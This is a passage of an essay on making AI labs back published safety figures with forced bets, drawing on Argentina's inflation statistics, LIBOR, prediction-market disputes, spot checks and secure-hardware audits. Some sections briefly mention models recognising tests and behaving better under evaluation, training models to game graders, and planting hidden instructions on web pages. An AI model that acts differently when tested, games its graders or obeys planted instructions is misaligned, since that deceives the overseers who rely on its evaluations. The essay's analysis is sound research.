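Betting also gives insiders a reason to keep quiet about errors they find. Suppose an employee discovers that the rate behind her lab's 1% claim is really 5%. She wins nothing if she tells her manager and the lab corrects the figure, but if she keeps quiet and stakes $1,000 on each of 100 draws, she makes $152,500 on average.

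An employee could make far more by causing a failure than by knowing how likely one is. With $1 million in escrow, an employee who takes all the available stakes on one draw, and knows only that the true failure rate is 5%, gains about $30,800 on average. One who can switch off a filter just before the draw wins $1 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) mentions a cruder version in France, where authorities are investigating whether someone heated an airport's temperature sensor with a hair dryer to win bets on the weather. Macey and Enriques want to ban contracts that people can manipulate. At an AI lab, however, those who know that a safeguard is weak often maintain it themselves.

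### Paying for the evidence instead

A whistleblower reward pays an employee for handing over evidence, so she doesn't need to stake any money and has no reason to keep the evidence secret. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays 10% to 30% of the money collected when a tip leads to sanctions above $1 million. If an authority collected a $5 million fine from a lab for a false safety claim and paid rewards on similar terms, the employee who exposed the claim would receive between $500,000 and $1.5 million.

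Such a reward encourages employees to report before a colleague does, although an employee who expects the fine to grow may still wait. It also lets the authority examine how the failure happened and refuse to pay an employee who caused it. A judge who rules only on whether an answer was prohibited would have to pay that employee.

But a reward based on fines pays only if the lab has broken a law and an authority is willing to act. A lab that claims 1% when the true figure is 5% may have broken no law. Even if it has, an employee who sees a one-in-ten chance that her report will lead to a $5 million fine can expect an average of only $100,000 from a 20% award, perhaps too little to risk her career for. A secret bet may tempt her more because it doesn't depend on either condition.

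Bets could also pay outsiders to find people who will talk. Astral Codex Ten's *Use Prediction Markets To Fund Investigative Reporting* proposes that journalists copy the short sellers at Hindenburg Research by betting on a story's effects before they publish it. In its example, $25 million is bet on a candidate for mayor of New York, and a scandal that changes his chances by one or two percentage points is worth $250,000 to $500,000. A reporter investigating an AI lab could similarly bet against its claimed failure rate. Her winnings would come from the lab's escrow and pay for the investigation, but her source would still risk losing a job without being paid.

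The escrow could pay, say, $100,000 to the first employee whose evidence made the lab correct a published figure, excluding anyone who had helped falsify that figure. The employee with the 5% figure would then gain from a correction. She might still prefer the $152,500 she could expect from quiet betting, unless the reward was larger or the lab was likely to catch her.

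## Who decides the bet when outsiders cannot check the result?

If outsiders can't check a claim, the easiest way to settle a bet on it is to ask the lab for the answer, but every bet then gives the lab more reason to falsify it. In the treasure-chest example, cheating cost the miner β + 1 dollars for each dollar staked on D, whereas a lab that settles its own bets gains that amount by cheating. If its model fails on a draw and the lab reports a pass, the lab keeps the stake and avoids paying β dollars for each dollar staked, so with b dollars staked it gains b(β + 1) dollars.

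At a claimed rate of 1% and a house edge of 0.01, $1 million in escrow covers $20,200 in stakes. If people bet that full amount, a single false report is worth about $1.02 million to the lab. Without any bets, it would be worth only what the lab gains from a slightly better number. A larger escrow strengthens Kraft's deterrent when a hash settles the bet, but here it increases the incentive to report falsely.

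### Argentina's inflation figures

Governments sell bonds whose payments depend on statistics they compile themselves. *Information Frictions, Reputation, and Sovereign Spreads* (Morelli and Moretti, 2022) reports that inflation-linked bonds made up almost a quarter of Argentina's debt in the late 2000s. The government owed more on these bonds when its official index showed higher inflation.

*Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes how Argentina's government took control of the country's price index. In 2006 the government pressed INDEC, the national statistics institute, to reveal which shops supplied its prices and to use controlled prices even for goods the shops didn't have. In February 2007 it fired senior staff, including Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index. Reported monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February.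 Bevacqua said that an official had tried to get her to drop decimals instead of rounding them. *Argentina's inflation problem* calculates that cutting a monthly rate of 1.9% to 1% in this way lowers the annual rate from 25.3% to 12.7%.

Outsiders could see that something was wrong with Argentina's official inflation figures. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) used prices collected daily from supermarket websites in five Latin American countries. In Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, average online inflation was close to the official figure. In Argentina it was 20.14% a year online and 8.38% officially. Taking a third of the online rate closely reproduced Argentina's official index, so Cavallo suspects that someone altered the overall index, not the individual prices.

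This was good evidence for deciding whether to trust the index, but it couldn't change what bondholders received, because the bonds paid according to the official figure. Between October 2007 and March 2011, the online index rose by more than 100% and the official one by 35%. A debt of 100 pesos that followed the official index would have grown to 135 pesos instead of about 200. The online index covers only supermarket goods, so this is a rough guide to what bondholders lost. In a survey experiment in December 2012, Cavallo and colleagues found that people responded to an official inflation rate of 10% much as they did to an unofficial rate of 20%. They had learned to add ten points to the official rate, but bondholders couldn't make that adjustment because their contracts named the official figure.

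In 2011 the government also imposed fines of 500,000 pesos on private consultants who produced rival figures, for refusing to share their methods. After a judge rejected the fines, the government threatened to prosecute the consultants.

The bonds probably did not cause the lying. Cavallo calls the savings negligible compared with the damage, and thinks the government was more likely hiding what it believed was a temporary rise in inflation, then found it harder and harder to admit the truth. The government's own pension funds held most of the linked debt, so much of the money it saved came from those funds. Argentina therefore shows that a producer can falsify the deciding figure for years in full view of its creditors, but it is weaker evidence that the debt motivated the falsification.

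Lost reputation did cost the government something. Morelli and Moretti studied Argentina's dollar bonds, whose payments didn't depend on inflation. In the first year, an unexpected underreport of inflation by one percentage point raised the bonds' spread (the extra interest investors demand for the risk of default) by about 10%. Later misreports had no measurable effect, apparently because investors already expected them, and the manipulation continued until December 2015. Once readers assume that a producer lies, another lie may do it little further harm.

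### Two bets on the same data

Argentina had also issued securities that paid out when its economy grew fast enough. Understating inflation makes real growth look higher, so the figures that saved the government money on its inflation-linked bonds could cost it money on these securities. In 2013 the government reported suspiciously strong growth even though it risked a payment of several billion dollars (MercoPress, 2013).

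Opposing bets like these may not keep a producer honest, because the government could use a different price measure for each. Cavallo found that the GDP deflator, the price index used to calculate real growth, began to rise much faster than the consumer price index in 2007, although the two had moved closely together before.

The government could also change how it measured GDP. In *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), the Court of Appeal explains that the contract defined GDP "as published by INDEC" and that each country chooses when to rebase, which means switching to a newer year's prices and methods. Moving from 1993 to 2004 prices would have cut measured growth for 2008 from 6.76% to 3.10%. Argentina rebased its figures for 2013 and said it owed nothing for that year.

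Investors sued in London and won about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in June 2024, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Court of Appeal rules on construction of securities* (2024). The case depended on one clause about adjusting the payment threshold after GDP is rebased. The investors had also argued that Argentina determined its GDP in bad faith, but the trial judge left that undecided because it wasn't necessary. They therefore won, more than ten years after the year in question, without any ruling on whether the figures were honest.

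Whoever controls the method can influence the result without inventing a number. *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the head of INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, resigned in February 2026 over the government's decision to delay an update to how the agency calculates inflation. An AI lab has the same kind of control if it can choose the grader, the system prompt and the version of a benchmark.

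### LIBOR

LIBOR is a closer parallel, because the banks that supplied the data stood to gain or lose money from the result. It was an interest rate that loans and financial contracts around the world used as a reference. Until 2014, according to *The Libor Scandal*, a panel of up to 18 banks each gave a daily answer for the rate at which they could borrow from other banks. The organisers dropped the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest.

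Dropping the extremes limits how far one bank can move the average but doesn't prevent manipulation. Suppose 16 banks answer and the average uses the middle eight. A bank whose honest answer is 2.50% gives a very low one instead. The organisers discard it, but the answer that was fourth-lowest, 2.42%, moves into the middle group. The average falls by 0.08/8, or 0.01 percentage points. On a three-month contract covering $10 billion, that is worth $250,000.

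In June 2012 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that Barclays had made false reports to benefit its trading positions, according to Competition Policy International's *On This Topic*. The problem seems to have gone beyond Barclays. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* examined banks' LIBOR answers from 2001 to 2012 and found patterns consistent with banks shading them to profit from positions linked to the rate and, in times of distress, to look creditworthy. A lab that settles its own bets would have similar motives, since reporting a low failure rate would win the bets and make its model look safe.

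Signs of manipulation disappear from all banks' submissions after investigations began in 2010. The way LIBOR was calculated stayed much the same until 2014, so the threat of penalties probably did more to stop manipulation than trimming the highest and lowest submissions. Banks could also submit a rate without having borrowed at it, because the question was hypothetical, so a single low answer was hard to prove false. Investigators needed legal powers to obtain the records that showed why banks had answered as they did.

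### A judge who is right 99% of the time

An independent judge has no stake in the answer but still makes mistakes. Suppose he misjudges one answer in a hundred, in either direction, and the lab's model really does fail 1% of the time. He correctly reports 99% of the failures and wrongly reports 1% of the acceptable answers as failures. The rate he reports is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 99% = 1.98%.

With a house edge of 0.01, betting against a 1% claim breaks even at almost exactly that rate. The honest lab's average profit falls from 49.5 cents per dollar staked to about a hundredth of a cent. With an edge of 0.001, the lab loses about 80 cents per dollar, and bettors can profit from the judge's mistakes alone, even when the claim is accurate.

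Nearly all the error comes from false alarms, because almost all the answers are acceptable. The error grows relative to the true rate as failures become rarer. If the true rate is 0.01%, the same judge reports 1.01%, about a hundred times the true rate.

The lab could allow for the judge's errors by claiming 1.98% from the start, since the bet is about what the judge will say. That works if everyone knows how often he errs, but the published figure would then depend on his error rate as much as on the model.

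A panel is better than a single judge. If three judges each err 1% of the time and decide by majority, the panel errs about 0.03% of the time and reports a true rate of 1% as 1.03%. With an edge of 0.001, the honest lab keeps about six of its nine cents. This assumes the judges err independently, which seems optimistic. An answer that discourages drug use but includes procedural detail, like those Anthropic's grader flagged, could mislead all three in the same way.

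### Votes by token holders

Polymarket sends disputed bets to a vote. Somebody first proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody objects within a short period. If somebody objects and the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters in the majority earn a reward, while voters in the minority lose a small part of their holdings.

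In March 2025, token holders used this system to settle a Polymarket market of about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. They voted "yes", although the two countries had signed nothing. One holder reportedly cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its guidance but refused refunds.

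A large holder can also influence how other people vote. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016) point out in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* that judges who earn money by agreeing with the majority have to predict each other's answers instead of giving their own. A voter who thinks "no" is true but expects "yes" to win earns more by voting "yes". Under a forced bet, the lab could buy tokens itself, and a $1.02 million swing on each draw would pay for many of them.

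Choosing the judges by lot makes it harder to buy a result. Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, propose juries drawn at random from a pool of people with verified identities. Each juror posts a bond and loses it if she doesn't vote or if reviewers rate her written reasons poorly. A jury of 11 has a corrupt majority about 1.2% of the time if 20% of a large pool is corrupt, and about 25% of the time if 40% is. The proposal is exploratory, and the Truth Post experience suggests that finding enough active jurors could be hard.

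Freeman and colleagues limit each judge's power in another way, by paying bettors according to the share of judges who say "yes". With 11 judges, one dishonest vote moves a $1.02 million payout by about $93,000, which is still far more than anyone would pay a judge for an afternoon's work. This payment rule also means that people are betting on how the judges will split rather than on the event itself.

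### Pressure on the person who knows

When a bet depends on a published report, bettors who stand to lose may pressure or threaten its writer. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. More than $14 million was staked on a Polymarket bet about Iranian strikes, and an intercepted missile wouldn't have counted. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* recounts that people asked Fabian to change the story, and somebody circulated a fake screenshot of him agreeing. One bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian. A man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened to spend at least that much to "finish" Fabian, and mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings.

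Fabian rechecked a 150-word item with the military and left it as it was. He admitted he had thought about changing it for a split second. Polymarket condemned the threats and banned the accounts involved.

A safety researcher whose test settled a bet would be in much the same position, and the people with money at stake might include those who give her access. A panel of judges who stay anonymous until they have ruled would be harder to threaten, but the public would also find it harder to spot a judge who has bet on the result.

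### Paying judges to agree

Peer prediction is a way of paying judges when nobody knows the right answer. It compares each judge's report with another's and pays for agreement, with the payments set so that each judge does best by reporting honestly if the other does too.

Simply paying judges for agreeing with each other doesn't work, because a judge can earn more by lying. Suppose judges find 10% of a model's answers prohibited. The cases are often borderline, so a judge who finds an answer prohibited expects a second judge to agree only 40% of the time. If agreement pays $1, she can expect 40 cents for telling the truth and 60 cents for calling the answer acceptable.

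Freeman and colleagues start from a rule called 1/prior, which pays more for agreeing on an unusual answer. In this example, each judge gets 90 cents if both say "prohibited", 10 cents if both say "acceptable" and nothing if they disagree. If the other judge is honest, a judge who finds the answer prohibited now expects 36 cents for saying so and 6 cents for saying "acceptable". One who finds it acceptable expects about 9 cents for saying so and 6 cents for saying "prohibited", so honesty earns more in both cases.

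Under this rule, however, judges could earn more by not reading the answers. If they all always say "prohibited", they agree every time and earn 90 cents per answer, while honest judges average 12 cents. Judges who worked together regularly would have good reason to drift into this uninformative agreement, and the lab would then lose bets whatever its model had done.

Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that the problem is hard to escape when judging properly takes effort, because judges can agree without doing the work if they coordinate on some easy-to-spot signal. For AI answers, the signal might be whether the model begins with an apology. One remedy is to have a trusted expert check some of the reports. But once such an expert is available, a simpler scheme is to pay each judge a flat fee unless the expert checks her work, in which case she is paid for agreeing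 with the expert. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that this scheme needed fewer expert checks than a large class of peer-prediction schemes with checks added. Anyone running a forced bet who can get a few expert checks may therefore not need peer prediction.

Judges who have also placed bets may be tempted to lie. Freeman and colleagues describe a market on which candidate leads the polls, where 10% of judges read only news that favours one side and another 10% read only news that favours the other. The market closes at 89% for the Democrat. A judge who checks a neutral source and sees the Democrat ahead expects other judges to agree at most 90% of the time. She would earn hardly more for telling the truth than for lying, so even a small bet the other way could tempt her to lie. Freeman and colleagues adjust the payments to make honesty equally attractive whichever candidate leads, and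 fund them with a fee on trades. This works if the question is clear and no judge has bet too much. Both conditions look hard to meet for a lab's claims, since someone with a large bet could become a judge or just as easily pay one.

In 2023, Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed self-resolving markets, which replace the judge with the last forecaster. People forecast one after another, and after each forecast the market may close at random. It then pays nearly everyone according to how close their forecast was to the final one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and has some information of her own, so her forecast is the best available stand-in for the truth. If everyone else forecasts honestly, each forecaster does best by being honest too.

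The method can only gather what its participants already know. If a hundred outsiders have read the same system card and none has seen the lab's logs, the last forecast is still an outsider's guess. That guess might help someone decide whether to bet, but taking a million dollars from a lab because outsiders agree that it is probably lying would be harder to justify, especially if some of them have bet against the lab.

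### Checking a few claims at random

A spot check is an expensive, reliable test applied to a randomly chosen share of claims. Suppose a lab gains G from a false claim, evaluators check it with probability q, and a lab they catch pays a stake S. Lying is unprofitable on average if

S > G/q.

If lying is worth $10 million to the lab and the chance of a check is 5%, the stake has to exceed $200 million to deter it. If the lab also had to give back the $10 million when caught, the threshold would fall only to $190 million, so recovering the gain makes little difference when checks are rare. If the lab keeps the gain but evaluators would recognise the lie in only 80% of checks, the stake has to exceed $250 million.

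Penalties this large make wrong verdicts expensive for honest labs. If 1% of checks on honest claims wrongly reject them, a lab with a $200 million stake loses an average of $100,000 per honest claim.

Checking important claims more often reduces the money needed to deter a lie. With a 50% chance of a check, $20 million is enough to deter the same lie. If every claim has the same 5% chance, a lab that lies in all of 20 claims gets caught at least once about 64% of the time, but one that lies only about the claim that matters gets caught 5% of the time. Evaluators could use bets to choose what to check. They could check the claims that attract the most money, plus some at random so that a lab couldn't divert them by having friends bet against harmless claims.

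Spot checks also reduce the cost of settling bets. If a judge examines one bet in 20 and returns the stakes on the others, a $50,000 investigation costs an average of $2,500 per bet. Hanson's lottery for paying judges uses the same idea. But cancelling most bets weakens the deterrent. A lab that claims 1% when its true rate is 5% loses about $30,800 on a fully backed draw, but only $1,540 on average if 19 bets in 20 are cancelled. Restoring the penalty would require payouts and escrow 20 times as large.

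In *Operator*, a protocol for staked claims (Shi and Joo, 2025), a producer posts a bond B behind a result. Anyone can challenge the result, and a bonded verifier rules on the challenge. Others can challenge that ruling, which then goes to another verifier, until nobody objects. Shi and Joo suggest using the protocol for model evaluation, including claims that a model rejects prohibited content. They require B to exceed F/P_e, where F is the cost of a challenge and P_e is the estimated chance that the result is wrong, but this condition leaves out what the lab gains from a false claim.

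If a challenge costs $50,000 and the chance of an error is one in four, any bond above $200,000 satisfies the condition and makes challenging profitable on average. But a lab that gains $10 million from the false result would lie even if it were certain to lose the bond. Shi and Joo conclude that cheating is irrational, which follows only if the lab has less to gain than it expects to lose. They also assume that somebody can demonstrate any error at a finite cost, and restrict the protocol to tasks where this is practical. Where errors are hard to notice, they suggest paying challengers to look, which amounts to a spot check.

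The rarer violations are, the more an evaluator has to examine. *GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) tested random rechecks on a method that saves work when comparing AI agents by accepting some provisional results without rerunning them. In runs where 2% of the accepted results were wrong, rechecking 150 at random exposed the problem 94.0% of the time and reduced wrong choices of agent from 31.5% of cases to none. But if only five workloads in 10,000 broke a lab's rules, a random sample of 150 would include a violation about 7% of the time.

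Those errors were accidental, and a lab that deliberately hid violations could cause worse ones. Choosing records at random keeps the lab from predicting which ones evaluators will check, but this protection works only if the lab can't change the records after learning which were picked. Evaluators inside the labs, such as METR's team at Anthropic, could do this work if their terms allowed the results to settle bets.

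### Proof that a test ran

Secure hardware lets a judge test a lab's model without the lab handing over the model or the judge handing over the questions, which the lab could train the model on. The lab first publishes a hash of the model's weights, a value that changes if anyone alters them. The lab and the judge then load the encrypted model and the encrypted questions into a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the questions and the program. Anyone can check the signature and compare the model's hash with the one the lab published.

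Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of such an audit in 2025 and tried it on a version of Llama 3.1. But the processor's signature is trustworthy only if its signing key stays secret, and the lab may own the machine. In October 2025 researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access, which a lab would have in its own data centre. The judge would be safer using a machine guarded by a third party.

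Cryptographic proofs do not rely on the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets the lab show, without revealing the weights, that a model with a given hash produced a given answer. Tobin South and colleagues showed in 2024 how to combine such proofs so that others can check a model's score on a whole test. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so it is expensive for the largest models and for long tasks.

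Either method could settle the recurring argument over whether the tested model is the released one. If the public service also ran on secure hardware and signed each answer, a customer could compare the hash of the model they were using with the hash of the tested model.

But a lab can run a genuine test many times and publish only the best score. If a model fails 3% of the time, about one in five runs of 100 requests will show a failure rate of 1% or less. To prevent this, the judge has to set the number of runs beforehand and draw the questions at random after the lab has published its claim. A future block's hash could supply the random numbers. That brings back the problem Kraft started with, except that the lab would need a miner's help to skew the numbers.

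A signature doesn't show that the test was good. A hundred easy requests, run correctly on the right model, are little evidence of how it handles hard ones. Poor elicitation and a model's awareness of the test can distort this judge's results as easily as any other's. The judge also needs a grader. Running a fixed AI grader in the same secure environment would stop either side from changing the grades, but a lab that knew which grader would be used could train its model to get high grades from it.

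### Which method suits which claim

These methods work best on different claims, and some claims need two of them.

| What the bettor disputes | How to settle it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate or benchmark score | Fresh questions from the judge, run in secure hardware | The model recognises the test, or the grader errs |
| Whether a safeguard resists attack | A private replay of the attack, then a random jury to rule on its severity | Jurors disagree about what counts as critical |
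| Whether the model lacks a dangerous capability | Evaluators with access, on a random share of claims | Poor elicitation hides the capability |
| How the model behaves in ordinary use | A random sample of the lab's logs | Nobody recognises the misbehaviour |
| Whether the lab followed its own procedure | A random sample of the lab's logs | The logs are incomplete |
| Whether the lab published or announced something | A token vote or a named judge | Unclear wording, or pressure on the judge |

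A bet on a safeguard needs a private replay of the attack, because publishing a working attack would help other attackers. Secure hardware can show that the attack worked on the right version, but only human jurors can decide whether the result is as serious as the contract requires. Peer prediction might help set the jurors' pay, with an expert checking some of their rulings.

Logs are harder to rely on because, as with Argentina's statistics, the producer writes the record that decides the bet. A lab could publish a hash of each day's logs, so that an evaluator who sampled them months later would notice any change, but the hash wouldn't reveal a workload that was never logged. Evaluators could look for missing entries by comparing the logged work with the total computing time the data centre recorded, though they could easily miss a small workload, and the lab would probably keep the data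 centre's record too.

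## How would labs and bettors behave once money was at stake?

A lab that can't alter the logs or influence the judge can still choose what to publish, and a forced bet applies only to published claims. A lab whose model fails 3% of the time could avoid every bet by publishing no failure rate. Some bettors would test models more carefully, but others might look for ways to win that make the models less safe.

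### Publishing less

In theory, silence should hurt the lab. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that if buyers know a seller could prove how good his product is, they should assume the worst when he doesn't. Suppose five labs have failure rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and customers know these rates but not which lab has which. If every lab stays silent, customers assume each has the average rate, 3%. The labs at 1% and 2% then gain by publishing. The average among the silent labs rises to 4%, so the lab at 3% publishes too, and after it the lab at 4%. Only the worst lab stays silent, and customers can infer that its rate is 5%.

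The argument assumes that publishing is free, but under a forced-bet rule a lab that publishes has to lock up money in escrow and risk a bad run. If a lab dislikes this as much as looking 1.1 percentage points worse to customers, the labs at 1% and 2% still publish, but the three worst labs do not.

Customers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence, and often they don't. Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in an experiment published in 2021. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing. The second player earned money for guessing the number accurately, and the first earned more when the guess was high. The first players mostly hid low numbers, and many second players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Filmgoers seem to make the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer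 and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 films released from 2000 to 2009 and found that hiding a film from critics before release raised its American box-office revenue by 10% to 30%. A lab's customers get even less feedback, since they seldom learn how often its model helps other people do harm.

Evidence from company reporting suggests that liability can make firms disclose either less or more. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 lawsuits and reported in 2009 that American companies disclosed less after being sued for misleading shareholders. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang found in 2018 that companies issued more profit forecasts after their states made one kind of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. But Joel Houston and colleagues, who studied three other legal changes, found in 2019 that companies issued fewer forecasts when the risk of a lawsuit fell, and that the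 drop was mainly in forecasts of bad news. One explanation is that shareholders can also sue a company for hiding bad news, so an early warning protects it. A lab could lose a forced bet only by publishing a false figure, so forced bets would probably push labs towards silence.

Voluntary guarantees haven't solved this problem, and a lab with something to hide could ignore them. Harper and Bambauer note that firms that guarantee their products often see substantial gains in business. TruthSeal, founded in 2011, tried to sell the same advantage to anyone who would back a statement with a cash bond. The company later closed, and Hayes-Roth, one of its founders, wrote its obituary. UVA Law reports that Gilbert and Arbel have since set up a nonprofit called Pledged to put their truth bounties into practice.

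Mandatory disclosure can reveal information that producers would rather withhold. Before the United States required nutrition labels in the 1990s, every low-fat salad dressing in a study by Alan Mathios carried one voluntarily, while most of the fattier dressings didn't. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell once the law required labels on them too, so many shoppers had evidently not realized that a missing label meant a fattier dressing.

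A forced-bet rule would therefore have to make labs publish claims as well as accept bets. A regulator would need to specify the set of requests, the configuration and the form of the answer. It could also assign a default claim, say a failure rate of 0.1%, to any lab that published no claim, and let people bet against it. A lab with a much higher rate would then do better to publish the real figure.

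### Claims that nothing can refute

A lab that has to publish something can still choose words that no event would contradict, such as "low" risk. Vagueness already helps American companies in court, where judges often dismiss shareholder lawsuits over generally optimistic statements because they consider the statements "puffery", meaning talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. According to Hayes-Roth, TruthSeal could judge whether its customers' claims were true, but only if the claims were worded carefully enough to show what would prove them false. Those customers wanted their claims to be testable, whereas a lab that did not would need someone else to write the contract.

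The lab could instead overstate its risk. Suppose its true failure rate is 1% and it claims 3%. Kraft's rule lets people bet that a failure won't happen, and with a house edge of 0.01 that bet pays about three cents per dollar staked. A bettor who stakes $100 makes $2 on average. If the lab had claimed 1% when the truth was 3%, she would have made about $51 on average from the same stake. To recover the cost of a $50,000 investigation from a single draw, she would have to stake about $2.5 million against the overstated figure, so only very rich bettors could keep labs from overstating their risk.

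Exaggerated warnings make real ones harder to notice. California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people about exposure to certain chemicals. Many post the warning without testing anything, because a sign costs almost nothing and omitting a required one can lead to a lawsuit. If every lab claimed a 5% failure rate just to protect itself, customers couldn't tell which models were dangerous.

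### Passing the test and absorbing the losses

If the judge draws from a known set of 10,000 requests, the lab can train its model on those requests until it fails on only 1% of them, while it still fails on 3% of similar requests outside the set. The published figure is then accurate for the set, so the bettor loses. Using new requests makes this harder, but a lab can still learn what kind of request the judge tends to use.

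More crudely, Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, whereas a model might learn to behave better in tests without anyone at the lab intending it.

A lab could also bet against itself through friends. In the earlier example, a lab that claims 1% has to accept only $20,200 in stakes per draw. If friends secretly using the lab's money place 90% of those bets, most of the winnings go back to the lab. A lab whose true rate was 5% would then lose about $3,100 per draw to real bettors instead of $30,800. Its claim would also appear to have survived heavy betting. American law already bans such sham trades on futures and securities markets, but a regulator would have to find out whose money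 each bettor was using.

The simplest response for a lab that misreports is to pay out on the bets it loses. If the judge makes one draw a week and genuine bettors stake the full amount each time, the lab with the 5% rate loses about $1.6 million a year. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company with that much money could treat the losses as a minor marketing expense. If the false claim is worth $10 million a year to the lab, the escrow has to be about $6.2 million before lying loses money. If the claim adds $1.5 billion to the company's value, which is 0.1% for a company worth $1.5 trillion, the escrow has to be about $940 million for a year of betting to cancel the gain.

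### Making the failure happen

In 1774, Britain banned people from insuring the lives of strangers, partly because many were using such policies to gamble. Insurance law still generally requires a policyholder to have something to lose from the event, which reduces the temptation to cause it. A forced bet deliberately drops this requirement by letting anyone bet.

How dangerous that is depends on the event. If a judge draws requests from a sealed set, an outsider can't do much to change the result. But suppose a lab claims a 0.1% chance that someone will steal its model's weights this year. With an edge of 0.001, a $2,000 stake would win about $1 million if the theft happened. A gang that was already considering the theft could place that bet first. Someone who had bet that a model would obey hidden instructions on ordinary web pages could plant thousands of them herself. Employees could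 sabotage a model even more easily, as in the earlier example of the switched-off filter. It would be safer to limit forced bets to sealed tests and leave thefts and disasters to other rules.

A bettor who finds a real weakness may do harm by how she reveals it. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Before telling the manufacturer, it took them to Muddy Waters, a short seller, in return for a share of the profits. Muddy Waters bet against St. Jude's shares and published a report, and the shares fell about 5% that day. The report left out the technical details an attacker would need, but patients learned that their pacemakers might be vulnerable months before a fix existed. Researchers at the University of Michigan disputed part of the evidence. In January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities,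 but said it knew of no harm to patients.

Muddy Waters had to go public to persuade other investors. Someone with a forced bet only has to convince the judge, so she has less reason to publish a dangerous finding or to spread a false alarm.

That advantage shrinks if she can also sell the lab's shares short. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Someone who had sold $50 million of its shares short could place a conspicuous $20,200 bet against a safety figure she believed to be accurate, hoping that investors would take it as a warning. A 1% fall in the share price would earn her $500,000, about 25 times what she could lose on the bet. Publishing the total staked against each lab would help honest bettors learn from each other, but it would also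 make this trick possible.

### Fees, stake limits and secrecy

Weak challenges are a minor problem when one draw settles everybody's bets, but they matter more when each challenge needs its own investigation, for instance to decide whether a jailbreak is critical. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer program, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports that had cost almost nothing to submit, many of them written with AI.

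Under a forced bet, a challenger at least loses her stake if she is wrong. But at odds of 49.5 to 1, she can try for $100,000 by staking about $2,000. A separate fee, refunded if she wins, would discourage more of the hopeless challenges. The table covers the case where a successful challenge pays $100,000, judging costs $50,000, and a losing challenger pays only the fee.

| Fee | Chance of success at which a challenge breaks even | Judging cost per success at that chance |
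|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | $5 million |
| $10,000 | 9% | $550,000 |
| $50,000 | 33% | $150,000 |

A fee that covers the full cost of judging would deter a researcher with a one-in-five chance of being right, and many researchers couldn't afford it anyway. A fee of around $10,000 looks like a tolerable compromise if other funding, such as a levy on labs, covers the rest.

Limits on individual stakes reduce the reward for sabotage. If nobody may stake more than $1,000 on a draw, someone who switches off a filter wins $49,500 instead of $1 million. But under this limit, an honest investigator who has spent $50,000 on evidence against the lab with the 5% rate needs about 33 draws to recover that money. People also evade such limits by opening several accounts, so enforcing the limit would require identity checks, which might deter anyone who depends on labs for work.

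Confidential submission has fewer drawbacks. The challenger sends the jailbreak to the judge and publishes only its hash, so she can later prove she had it first. The judge tells the lab at once so it can start on a fix, and settles the bet on the version the lab released. A challenger who leaks the method before the fix is ready forfeits her winnings. Other bettors would have to wait for the details, and users would unknowingly keep relying on a weak safeguard. The secrecy should therefore end on a fixed date, whether or not the lab has finished the fix.

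### Who could make a lab accept bets?

No American or European law appears to require a company to bet with the public, and American law might forbid it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, sets out the main rules in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The legal definition of a swap includes a contract whose payment depends on whether an event occurs, if the event could have financial, economic or commercial consequences. A market that offers such contracts to the general public has to register as an exchange. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement* explains that, outside an exchange, only "eligible contract participants" can legally enter into swaps, and qualifying generally requires $10 million or more. A researcher who bets $100 directly with a lab might therefore be breaking the law.

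She might avoid the swap rules if her bet counted as a consumer wager, because regulators have said that ordinary consumer transactions are not swaps. State gambling laws could apply instead. American courts disagree about how to separate swaps from gambling, and have ruled both for and against states that tried to regulate prediction markets.

A bet about a single company may also fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission's jurisdiction. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, a swap is "security-based" if it depends on an event that directly affects the finances of one company that has issued securities, even if its shares don't trade publicly. A forced bet arguably meets that test because the lab pays whenever it loses.

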